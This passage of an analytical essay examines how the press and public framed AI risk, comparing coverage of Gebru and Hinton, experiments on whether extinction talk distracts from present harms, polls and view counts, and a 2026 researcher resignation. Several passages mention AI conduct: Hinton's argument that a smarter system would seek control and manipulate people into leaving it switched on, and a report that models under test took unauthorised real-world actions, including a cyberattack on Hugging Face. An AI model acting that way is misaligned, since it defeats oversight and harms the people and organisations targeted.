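|---|---|---|---|
| Metz and Wakabayashi | Gebru | "well-respected Google researcher" | Minority hiring, bias in AI |
| Los Angeles Times | Gebru | "Google AI ethicist" | A quarrel about diversity and a paper |
| KUNC | Gebru | "accomplished scientist" | Suppression of research |
| MIT Technology Review | Gebru | "star ethics researcher" | Four risks of language models |
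| Metz | Hinton | "Godfather of A.I." | Falsehood, lost jobs, a later threat to humanity |
| Allyn | Hinton | None in the passage on his warnings | Machines taking control, election disinformation |
| Fortune | Hinton | "trailblazer" | Misuse by "bad actors" |
| Korn | Hinton | "Godfather of AI" | Machines "getting control over us" |

These are only eight articles, and they don't support the complaint that reporters belittled Gebru. Nearly all the labels are respectful, and Fast Company later called her "a giant in the world of AI". But "ethicist" suggests someone who comments on a technology from outside, although Gebru had designed audio circuits at Apple and had a doctorate in computer vision. "Godfather", by contrast, implies that Hinton created the technology he is worried about.

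The verbs also differ, since Gebru "says" she was fired while Hinton "warns". Much of that was unavoidable, because Google disputed her version and a careful editor could not print it as fact. Nobody disputed that Hinton had left, so he could devote his interviews to AI, whereas early reports on Gebru had to devote much of their space to who had sent which email.

The biggest difference is in how the harms were covered. Of the four reports on Gebru, only MIT Technology Review's explained the alleged problems with language models at any length, and its writer had obtained a draft of the unpublished paper from Bender. The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021) returned to the problem of bias three months later, so readers could learn about it, but most of them had never used a language model. By May 2023 many of them had tried ChatGPT. Journalists also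 tend to favour eminent people who have changed their minds.

### "Existentially serious"

The first question about Hinton's silence came on 2 May, the day after the *Times* story, when the CNN presenter Jake Tapper asked whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers, and named Gebru. Tapper referred to Gebru as a man, and Hinton corrected him. According to the CNN (2023) transcript, Hinton then said that the whistleblowers had "rather different concerns from mine", that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over.

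Hinton may have meant only that biased software doesn't threaten human existence, which is true, and Gebru had never claimed otherwise. Or he may have meant that her concerns mattered less, which is how his critics understood the remark.

Mitchell replied the next day in an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) carried. She was upset that Hinton had not used his position during his decade at Google, especially when Gebru lost her job. She listed discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography as already hurting people, and said that he was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off".

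Meredith Whittaker went further that week, calling Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She had helped to organise Google employees against a Pentagon drone contract and left in 2019. She said she was pushed out, while the company said she chose to leave.

She argued that warnings only work if the people who give them are safe, and that a senior colleague who stays silent while the company punishes them is "tacitly endorsing" the punishment. On Hinton's remark that it is easier to speak after leaving, she said, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong", but added that employees who refuse together to do the work have more power. This is her best argument, and it holds whether or not AI threatens humanity.

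She also objected to the word "existential". The harms happening now fall hardest on black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, and can threaten a person's survival. She heard Hinton's comment as "Those aren't existential to me." Her protest about whose lives count is fair, though she uses the word in a different sense from his.

Her third point was that the scenario itself is "largely kind of made up", because there is no evidence that language models have a spark of consciousness and people can still unplug the servers. This point is weaker than her others, because Hinton's argument about machines seeking control as a subgoal doesn't require them to be conscious. Whittaker also didn't address his comment to Tapper that a cleverer system would manipulate people into doing what it wanted, which might include leaving it switched on.

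*These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, which Rolling Stone India reprinted from the American magazine in August 2023, gave the ethics account its fullest popular telling. It profiled Gebru, Buolamwini and three other researchers: Safiya Noble, who found in the early 2010s that a Google search for "Black girls" returned racist pornography; Rumman Chowdhury, whose team at Twitter showed that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white women's faces; and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who studies people whom automated systems shut out of housing and benefits. The article describes harm that has already happened to named people, such as Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested on a false facial recognition match when she was eight months pregnant and held for 11 hours.

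The magazine also put the questions to Hinton, who said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He stood by his ranking, calling replacement by a more intelligent machine "a more serious threat to humanity" than bias and discrimination, although he said these "need to be confronted urgently".

The article rejects 2023 as the start of AI ethics but accepts it as the start of concern about extinction, leaving out everyone who had worked on that question since 2000. It quotes the extinction statement and asks how "that risk" would have changed if people had listened to Gebru, as if better training data would have dealt with machines taking control. It also treats the "AI Doomers" as a new class of powerful men who began speaking up in 2023 about products they had just released.

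### Whether leaving them out is an error

Historians of the extinction argument can reasonably reply that Gebru, Buolamwini and Chowdhury may belong in its history as critics, but hardly as founders, because they rejected it. In 2016 Gebru told fellow researchers, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world"; she worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance" in their own community. Buolamwini told *Rolling Stone* that lives are at stake, but "not because of some super intelligent system". Chowdhury thinks that people fear extinction because they are too rich, white or male to have much else to fear.

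The reply is sound for a work with that narrow a subject. Neither Burden and colleagues' history nor Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs to cover facial recognition.

The argument that the ethics researchers warned of something else works less well for popular histories with a wider subject. The Week's review of 2023 starts with people's fear for their jobs and goes on to threats to humanity, so a difference of subject doesn't justify leaving the researchers out, though it would be fair to leave them out because they had warned in other years. Holt's film, which its festival billed as definitive, includes a mother whose son died after a long involvement with a chatbot. That is a present harm, so if Gebru's field is missing, as the reviews suggest, a difference of subject doesn't explain it. *The AI Doc* does interview both Gebru and Bender.

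Lichtenberg's list of departures falls between the two. His article is about the claim that AI could kill everyone, which would justify starting with Hinton. But he counts "safety-motivated" exits and includes Jan Leike, who complained that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. An employee who lost her job over a paper on the dangers of her company's main technology isn't obviously a worse fit for that category than Leike.

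### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Whittaker called Hinton's alarm a distraction, and others made similar criticisms. The editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer and now runs an AI company in which Hinton has invested, told the Associated Press that such talk was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". A House of Lords committee said much the same, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Experts had already raised this worry in 2022, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*.

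None of these people measured whether warnings about existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first and third experiments had 3,000 and 4,800 American participants, and the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five news headlines with their opening lines, either all about AI as a catastrophic threat, all about its immediate harms, or all about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years,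 and how much those outcomes would matter.

If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The results were:

| Effect of the extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
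| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six results on immediate harms suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from them. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance even if no effect existed. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the threshold (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third study. After the same correction, the only reliable rise in concern about immediate harms was in the first study. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to cause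 them, whatever they had read.

This is decent evidence that a person can worry about both, but it has limits. Participants answered right after reading five headlines, and they could rate everything highly without having to choose. By 2024, extinction stories had also been in the news for a year, so even the control group had probably come across the idea already.

More importantly, critics such as Whittaker worry mainly about institutions rather than individuals. Front-page space and ministers' time are limited, so attention to rogue AI leaves less for harms such as wrongful arrests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that, at this institutional level, influential agendas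 do push documented harms out of view.

To test that, somebody would have to compare grants, hearings and news coverage on bias or surveillance before and after May 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the extinction statement. The anecdotal evidence is mixed. *Rolling Stone* complained that the voluntary measures President Biden agreed with AI companies in July had no enforcement behind them. But the same article reports that Biden invited Buolamwini to a closed meeting that summer, where she raised a wrongful arrest with him. It also reports that in August the White House supported an event, co-led by Chowdhury's organisation, at which thousands of people looked for flaws in the leading companies' chatbots.

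## Did Hinton's departure change public attention?

The 2023 founding story partly depends on the claim that people began to worry about AI because Hinton left Google and spoke out. But ChatGPT had been available for five months by then, and the pause letter had been in the news for a month. If Hinton deserves the credit, attention must have risen after 1 May by more than it would have if he had retired quietly.

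"Attention" could also mean reading more about AI in general, worrying more about it, or thinking more about extinction in particular, and Hinton could have changed one of these without changing the others.

The main candidates would each have left a different pattern:

| Event | When the public heard | What should follow if it was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Interest in AI of every kind rises over the winter |
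| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Interest rises again from the middle of March |
| The pause letter | 29 March 2023 | Talk of risk jumps at the end of March |
| Hinton's departure | 1 May 2023 | Talk of risk jumps in early May and stays up all month |
| The extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Little changes until June, when talk of extinction jumps |

The events overlapped, so only a measure with weekly or daily readings could separate their effects on public attention. The pause letter was a response to GPT-4, and Hinton's warning would probably have meant much less to people who had never seen a chatbot. He had also spoken about extinction on *CBS Mornings* in March, and Altman testified to the Senate halfway between Hinton's departure and the statement.

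### Polls

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that public opinion changed that year. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It had risen to 52 per cent when Pew surveyed 11,201 people between 31 July and 6 August 2023, and it was 52 per cent again in June 2026. Across these four surveys, the whole change occurred in the roughly eight months between the second and the third.

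That is good evidence of a change in 2023, but little evidence that Hinton's departure caused it. GPT-4, the pause letter, his departure and the extinction statement all came between Pew's two surveys, and ChatGPT was a few weeks old at the time of the first. Pew's question was also about AI in daily life, so people could have been thinking of their jobs or privacy.

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, the total was 43 per cent. YouGov recorded 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent again that June.

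The November figure was slightly lower than April's, though it should have been higher if the events of May had left people more afraid of extinction. Sampling error and rounding could account for much of the difference, and a scare in May could have worn off by November. The April poll came five days after newspapers reported the pause letter, so its figure may already have been unusually high. The question was also the last of three, and earlier questions can influence later answers. Even in April, YouGov found in a follow-up poll that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

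The best-timed polls come from Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to effective altruism. In April 2023, it asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. It chose this wording because its researchers thought YouGov's question was ambiguous, since people might be "concerned" about extinction because they think it likely, because it would be terrible, or because they actually worry about it. Rethink Priorities repeated its own question with 2,407 people on 2 and 3 June, a month after Hinton's departure and a few days after the extinction statement.

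Adults' worry hardly changed between April and June. An estimated 71 per cent worried only a little or not at all in April, compared with 68 per cent in June. Across the full range of answers, a randomly chosen adult from June would be more worried than one from April 52 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. No change would give 50 per cent, which was within the margin of error.

Even if the small rise was real, it spans both May events, so nobody can attribute it to Hinton's departure. The June poll also showed respondents the extinction statement, which probably raised their reported worry if it came before the question about worry. An estimated 58 per cent of adults supported the statement and 22 per cent opposed it. People can evidently agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without worrying about AI from day to day.

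Pew's large rise and Rethink Priorities' tiny one are compatible if most of the change came before mid-April. There is some evidence for this from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks. Its researchers asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. In December 2022, 6.9 per cent named AI unprompted, and in April 2023, 12.3 per cent did. The researchers thought that coverage of ChatGPT might explain the increase. The evidence is weak because the April figure represents only about 43 of 350 people, all recruited online, but it fits the Pew result. Hinton was still at Google for most or all of the time between the two surveys.

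The same researchers then showed each participant one news item about AI and extinction. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item. A single report can thus raise readers' concern, at least for a few minutes. Hinton's interviews may have done the same for millions of people, with the effect fading before any poll was taken.

### Press counts

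*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) contains the most detailed count of news coverage. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The abstract describes this as a tenfold increase, but the averages show a little over a sixfold increase.

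The tone changed as well. Two people each classified the same 400 sentences about danger, 200 from before ChatGPT's launch and 200 from after it. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Words such as "warn" became up to three times as common. Much of the shift came from reports of fraud and abuse, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled.

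Ryazanov and colleagues divide their articles only at 30 November 2022, so their comparison cannot show whether "warning" became more common after Hinton's departure, as one would expect. The second period runs to the end of May 2023 and includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the first two days of the extinction statement. They also left out sites that require a subscription, including the *New York Times*, which broke the Hinton story. Each article has a publication date, so somebody could divide the same collection again at 29 March and 1 May 2023.

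Other counts are coarser:

- *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) gives the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk. It rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. These are yearly figures.
- *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorts Swedish articles by the kind of risk they discuss. From January 2023 the number about short-term risks rose most, while the number about long-term risks, including extinction, rose more modestly. Most articles made no argument about risk at all.
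- Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, and a clear increase from around 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the first of them in 2007.

Nerlich's search is the most closely related to the founding story. She calls Hinton a "new player" in 2023 and writes that the discussion of existential risk exploded that year, but she gives no weekly or monthly totals. Her search would also miss any article that used "extinction" without the phrase "existential risk". As personal evidence, she adds that when she started drafting her article, she had heard of alignment only in connection with car tyres.

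Hinton may have changed what journalists wrote more than how much they wrote. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 per cent of the media coverage given to such experts in Britain and the United States. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in another sample, which covered four outlets over 11 years. When so few people supply the quotations and the stories, one eminent scientist's change of mind could alter what readers hear about AI without adding many articles, but these counts don't show whether that happened.

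There are examples of attention from legislatures, such as von der Leyen's use of the extinction statement, but no suitable data series. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also point to SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. These two cases are signs of the Center's influence rather than Hinton's, and they can't establish a trend. Parliaments publish dated transcripts of their debates, so counting daily mentions of AI and extinction would be tedious but not difficult.

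The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* lists the *New York Times*, CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC among the outlets that covered the center's statement. Many of these large outlets had also covered Hinton, and the list doesn't show which story got more space.

### The spring of 2023, week by week

Search data could in principle separate the effects of events a few weeks apart. Ryazanov and colleagues plot Google searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT", which rose sharply right after ChatGPT's launch, but they don't plot searches for Hinton or extinction.

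Wikipedia offers a similar measure in actual view counts. Its volunteers publish a weekly list of the most-read English articles. The figures below are views of the article "ChatGPT", taken from *Long live machine, the future supreme* (Igordebraga, TheJoebro64 and colleagues, 2023) and the later reports *Top 25 Report/April 16 to 22, 2023*, *Coronation, chatbot, celebs*, *Celebs, controversies and a chatbot in the public eye* and *Are you afraid of spiders?*.

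| Week in 2023 | Views of "ChatGPT" | Event that week |
|---|---|---|
| 19–25 March | 1,774,068 | |
| 26 March–1 April | 2,102,375 | The press reports the pause letter |
| 2–8 April | 1,957,207 | |
| 9–15 April | 1,699,710 | |
| 16–22 April | 1,720,995 | |
| 23–29 April | 2,150,517 | |
| 30 April–6 May | 1,683,770 | Hinton's departure |
| 7–13 May | 1,759,107 | |
| 14–20 May | 1,575,194 | Altman at the Senate |
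| 21–27 May | 1,506,373 | |
| 28 May–3 June | 1,354,094 | The extinction statement |
| 4–10 June | 1,635,172 | |
| 11–17 June | 1,777,074 | |

Weekly views averaged about 1.90 million before Hinton's departure, 1.63 million between the departure and the extinction statement, and 1.59 million afterwards. The weeks start on Sundays, so these periods miss the exact dates by a day or two. If Hinton's departure had led many people to read about ChatGPT, average views should have risen in the middle period.

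Views fell by 22 per cent in the week Hinton left Google, but the previous week's figure was the highest in the table, and the fall left views close to their mid-April level. Views rose by 19 per cent in the week of the pause letter and by 25 per cent in the last full week of April, when none of the candidate events took place. Ordinary variation was therefore large enough to produce the rise in the week of the pause letter and to hide a modest effect from Hinton's departure.

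Traffic was high in all 13 weeks. "ChatGPT" was the most-read English Wikipedia article of 2023, with 49,490,406 views (Fortune, 2023), or about 950,000 in an average week. Interest in the chatbot was therefore already well above its average for the year when Hinton gave his warning.

The volunteers don't mention Hinton in their comments. They connect that week's interest in ChatGPT with the Hollywood writers' strike, which began on 2 May and was partly about AI. No article about Hinton made the week's top ten. The tenth-place article, on George III, had 928,040 views.

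The series measures curiosity about a product, whereas somebody alarmed by Hinton's interview would more likely look up Hinton. The views also don't closely follow use of the chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had 5.7 per cent fewer unique visitors in June than in May, yet views of the Wikipedia article climbed in the first half of June. So the table is decent evidence that Hinton didn't increase interest in ChatGPT, but very weak evidence about whether he increased interest in AI risk.

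### The series that would settle it

A suitable series would count, for each day from November 2022 to the autumn of 2023, the articles in a fixed set of newspapers that mention both AI and human extinction. The set would have to include the *New York Times*. Daily views of the Wikipedia articles on Hinton and on existential risk from AI would be a useful check. A researcher could then fit a simple model:

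attention = *a* + *bt* + *c*₁(letter) + *c*₂(Hinton) + *c*₃(statement) + error

Here *t* is the number of days since the start and *b* is the existing trend, which would account for the gradual spread of ChatGPT. Each term in brackets is 0 before its event and 1 from that day on. The coefficient *c*₂ would then estimate how many more articles a day appeared after 1 May than expected from the trend and the pause letter. Further terms could allow for GPT-4, the Senate hearing and brief spikes.

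Daily figures matter because only 29 days separate Hinton's departure from the eve of the extinction statement, and weekly data would give only four readings. Measuring attention to extinction rather than to AI in general would also help exclude the effect of the writers' strike, which started a day after the *Times* article and was about pay and jobs.

The model still couldn't show whether Hinton's warning would have worked without ChatGPT. That would require a comparable warning from before ChatGPT's launch. The closest are probably Hawking's and Musk's warnings in 2014, which changed little, but the comparison is imperfect because neither man had built the technology.

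### Jacob Coxon and the 100 million views

The same problem of cause arose in September 2026. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September he announced his resignation in a long social media post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

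Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 got about 1 million in 48 hours. If the view counts are taken at face value, Coxon reached about 16 times as many people as Leike and 100 times as many as Sharma.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, even if they don't read it, and one person can account for several views. The site's software determines who is shown a post, and it may have worked differently in 2024. The totals also cover different periods. Lichtenberg himself mistakes views for accounts, and seeing a post for agreeing with it, when he later writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" are telling us that the subject has become acceptable.

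Comparing Coxon with Hinton is harder still. Hinton gave his warning to a newspaper, which has no public view counter, and then repeated it on television and radio around the world. Some people read the whole interview, others saw only a headline, and many heard about it from somebody else, so there is no way to convert its reach into views on X. A fair comparison would count articles in the same newspapers in the two weeks after each resignation, or ask the same poll question before and after each one.

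The gap between Coxon and the two earlier posts is so large that some of it is probably real. Explaining it is another matter, because several things had changed by September:

- Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger endorsed his account, and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".
- That summer, AI models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.
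- More than 1,000 employees of the leading companies had signed July's letter about slowing AI development.
- Americans had turned against data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices.

Lichtenberg prefers the last explanation, because Coxon had an audience that was already angry with the industry and Hinton did not. He also considers that the post may have spread mainly because it was already spreading. The timing fits the last explanation only loosely. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, but Sharma's resignation that February drew a much smaller response. Pew's June survey doesn't support the explanation either, since general concern about AI was no higher than in August 2023. People worried about their electricity bills also have no obvious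 reason to share a post about extinction.

The endorsements from inside Anthropic seem a better explanation, because Lichtenberg mentions no equivalent in Leike's case or Sharma's. But Coxon's post may have drawn the endorsements because it was already spreading, and it is impossible to tell without hour-by-hour figures.

Politicians also responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg thinks none of the earlier warnings got such an immediate response from both parties. These reactions are better evidence of public importance than the view count, because politicians put their names to them. However, Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

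### A new turning point

Some journalists soon described 2026 the way others describe 2023. A week after Coxon resigned, *TIME* published Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, with a summary that said the resignation had "put AI safety in the spotlight". Lichtenberg and Axios had drawn much the same conclusion days earlier.

Similar language had appeared at the end of 2023. In a retrospective carried by Newsday, the Associated Press wrote that AI "went mainstream in 2023", and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li spoke of an "inflection moment" and a "public awakening". The article named ChatGPT as the catalyst and dated the year's first panic to January, when schools began to block it. It mentioned esteemed scientists who feared for humanity's existence but did not name Hinton. The Week's review that year did include him, so journalists had not yet agreed on who the central figure was.

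Not everybody treated Coxon's resignation as the beginning. Nolan called such resignations "not uncommon", wrote that the worries were "not necessarily new", and cited the 2022 survey of AI researchers, which predated ChatGPT. *Semafor* put the longer history in its headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The article, which had a photograph of Hinton at the top, quoted Paul Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and introduced him through the safety paper he had written with Dario Amodei in 2016.

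## Why the story is easy to tell

Journalists need events to report, and busy writers copy earlier accounts. Habits like these would help the 2023 founding story spread even if nobody promoted it or cared when AI safety began.

### A resignation has a date

News reports need a recent event. Before 2023, AI safety consisted mostly of papers, grants and small conferences spread over two decades, and few of them gave an editor a reason to run a story on a particular day. Hinton was a scientist who left a famous company on a known date and was willing to explain why.

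The best comparison is with the warning about extinction that Hinton gave CBS in March, five weeks before the news of his departure. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quoted that warning in its report on his departure, and some readers presumably came across it only because he had resigned. The comparison is imperfect, because he was more definite in May and other newsrooms tend to follow the *New York Times*. But the speaker and the danger were the same, and the main new fact was that he had left.

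The resignation also changed how journalists presented interviews that were about something else. Lazarus (2023) writes in *The godfather of AI* that the *Times* published the news of the resignation ten minutes before he met Hinton in London, so he had probably arranged the interview without knowing about it. Most of the interview is about how digital minds differ from brains and how they might take control, but the *Spectator* ran it under the headline "why I left Google".

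Something similar happened with toxic waste in the 1970s. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes the scare at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls that developers had built around an old canal holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a law on contaminated sites before newspapers took up the story in 1978, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to the law's passage in 1980. A history of the law could open with the drafting, but most readers would find the neighbourhood more interesting.

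Having a date isn't enough to make an event the start of the story, though. The Puerto Rico conference, Musk's remark about summoning a demon and Gebru's removal from Google all had dates, but few popular histories of AI risk start with any of them.

### The convert

In a conversion story, a person's change of mind is both the turning point and the proof. Joshua Rothman, the *New Yorker*'s ideas editor, told a short one when a radio host asked why Hinton mattered so much. He said Hinton had worked on the technology when nobody thought it would succeed, had "ultimately been proven right", and was now scared.

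The second part of that story makes the third more convincing, since a man who was right about neural networks when most experts were wrong might be right again. His forecasting record is more mixed than this suggests. In 2016 he predicted that AI would be much better than doctors at reading medical images by 2021. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he said he had been wrong.

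People usually explain the convert's credibility by what he stands to lose. Someone who criticises a project he profits from has good reason to keep quiet, so listeners conclude that he means it. Hinton reasoned similarly about his own praise of Google. *Heed the warning signs?*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes him as saying that there were good things about Google he wanted to discuss, and that his comments would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore".

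Quoting this remark as if it were about his warnings would be wrong, because the same logic implies the opposite about them. While Hinton worked for Google, praising the company carried no risk for him, but raising alarm about its technology might have. After he left, raising alarm was less risky. If statements are more credible when they are risky to make, the interview he gave CBS as a Google employee should count for more than anything he said in May.

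Leaving Google probably didn't cost Hinton much money. He had worked there only half time, and he told Thompson that he had decided to retire at 75 anyway and "didn't just leave in order to talk about the dangers of AI". Gebru and Mitchell, by contrast, lost jobs they wanted to keep. Hinton risked his reputation more than his income, since he was saying that his life's work might turn out to be a disaster, and eminent colleagues such as LeCun disagreed. But the warning also reflected well on him, because it implied that the technology he had backed for 50 years worked extremely well.

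Retellings that leave out Hinton's retirement make his departure from Google look like a bigger sacrifice. Three days after the news broke, Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns".

Hinton's change of mind was less sudden than it sounds. Daily Times' *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* quotes a 2021 speech to graduates in Mumbai in which he called autonomous weapons "much more terrifying" than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". So he was already worried about AI, and his change of mind was about how soon robots might take over.

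Hinton has given more than one account of how he came to fear AI. He told Lazarus that he was shocked when Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He told Thompson that the fear came at the beginning of 2023, while he was trying to work out how a language model could run on 30 watts, about what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. He realised that many identical copies of a digital model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned, which brains can never do. Both accounts could be true, but a history is easier to write if he changed his mind in a single moment.

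It is unclear whether converts really persuade people by paying a price. In an older experiment, Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, presented a speaker against alcohol as a former alcoholic, and participants rated him more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller. A newer experiment points elsewhere. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, showed 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and later came to support them:

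- In the first video he only made the case for the crops.
- In the second he also went through his old beliefs and called them myths.
- In the third he explained as well why he had changed his mind. He had realised that he relied on science when he argued about climate change and opposed it when he argued about crops.

People who saw either conversion video rated Lynas's arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than people who saw the first video, but they didn't find him significantly more credible. People who rated the arguments higher were also more favourable to the crops. His explanation of why he had changed his mind had no measurable additional effect.

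If this carries over to Hinton, his conversion helped because a convert has to state the opposing view and answer it. He did that with Lazarus, saying that he had thought brains were better than computers for 49 of his 50 years in the field and explaining why he no longer did. But most people saw a headline, which reported his conversion without his argument. The groups in the experiment also differed less than the researchers intended, because more than half of the people who saw the first video said that Lynas had changed his mind, although he hadn't mentioned it.

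Converts can also lose credibility if they attack their old group too much, according to Columbia Business School's *Former Skeptics Can Be Your Best Spokespeople*. Hinton's praise for Google may have protected his credibility, whether or not he intended it to.

### Credit for the already famous

The sociologist Robert Merton named the "Matthew effect" after a verse in Matthew's Gospel, in which whoever has much gets more and whoever has little loses even that. *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* defines it as scientists giving famous colleagues a great deal of recognition for a piece of work and unknown ones little for work of about the same quality. Much of Merton's evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. He relied on them so heavily in his first article, *The Matthew Effect in Science*, that he later said Zuckerman should have been its co-author, which makes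 the article a fair example of the effect.

His later essay gives citation counts for two papers that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby wrote together and published back to back, with each man listed first on one. Other scientists cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the other about 310 times. The two men attributed the difference to Lewontin's greater fame among the geneticists who read the papers. That may be right, but one paper described a method and the other its results, so readers could have had other reasons to cite the results paper more often.

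The effect fits popular accounts of Hinton's science well. Lazarus writes that in 2012 Hinton "developed a deep-learning AI" that became the intellectual foundation for ChatGPT. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh interviewers that his students Sutskever and Krizhevsky had developed it "with my help". When Thompson credited him with the field's founding insight, that computers should imitate the brain, Hinton called this "a nice myth" and said Turing and John von Neumann had thought of it in the 1950s. Merton's laureates similarly admitted that they got more than their share of the credit.

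Merton's idea about recognition fits Hinton's warnings less well. It applies to contributions of about equal quality, and the closest candidate is the argument about machines seeking control, which Steve Omohundro had published 15 years before Hinton made it. But Hinton wasn't presenting a discovery, and Merton was writing about recognition from informed colleagues, not the general public. Informed colleagues don't seem to have made the mistake of dating AI safety to Hinton's departure, which the field's own chronology omits from its summary of 2023.

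Fame can't be the whole explanation. The founding story doesn't start with Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and signed the pause letter a month before Hinton left Google, or with Stephen Hawking, who was more famous than either of them.

Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, proposed a companion idea, the "Matilda effect", for the way women scientists lose credit or are overlooked. It might apply to Gebru and Mitchell's warning about fake text, since anyone who credits Hinton with that warning is crediting him with something they had published two years earlier. It doesn't apply to the warning about extinction, because they never made it.

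*The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science* (2006) defends an explanation of the Matthew effect in which people get the credit they deserve. Hinton's defenders could argue similarly. Most newspaper readers can't judge an argument about subgoals, but they can reasonably take it more seriously when it comes from someone who helped build the technology. If Hinton persuaded people whom Omohundro never reached, he deserves credit for persuading them, though not for the argument.

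### How writers copy a date

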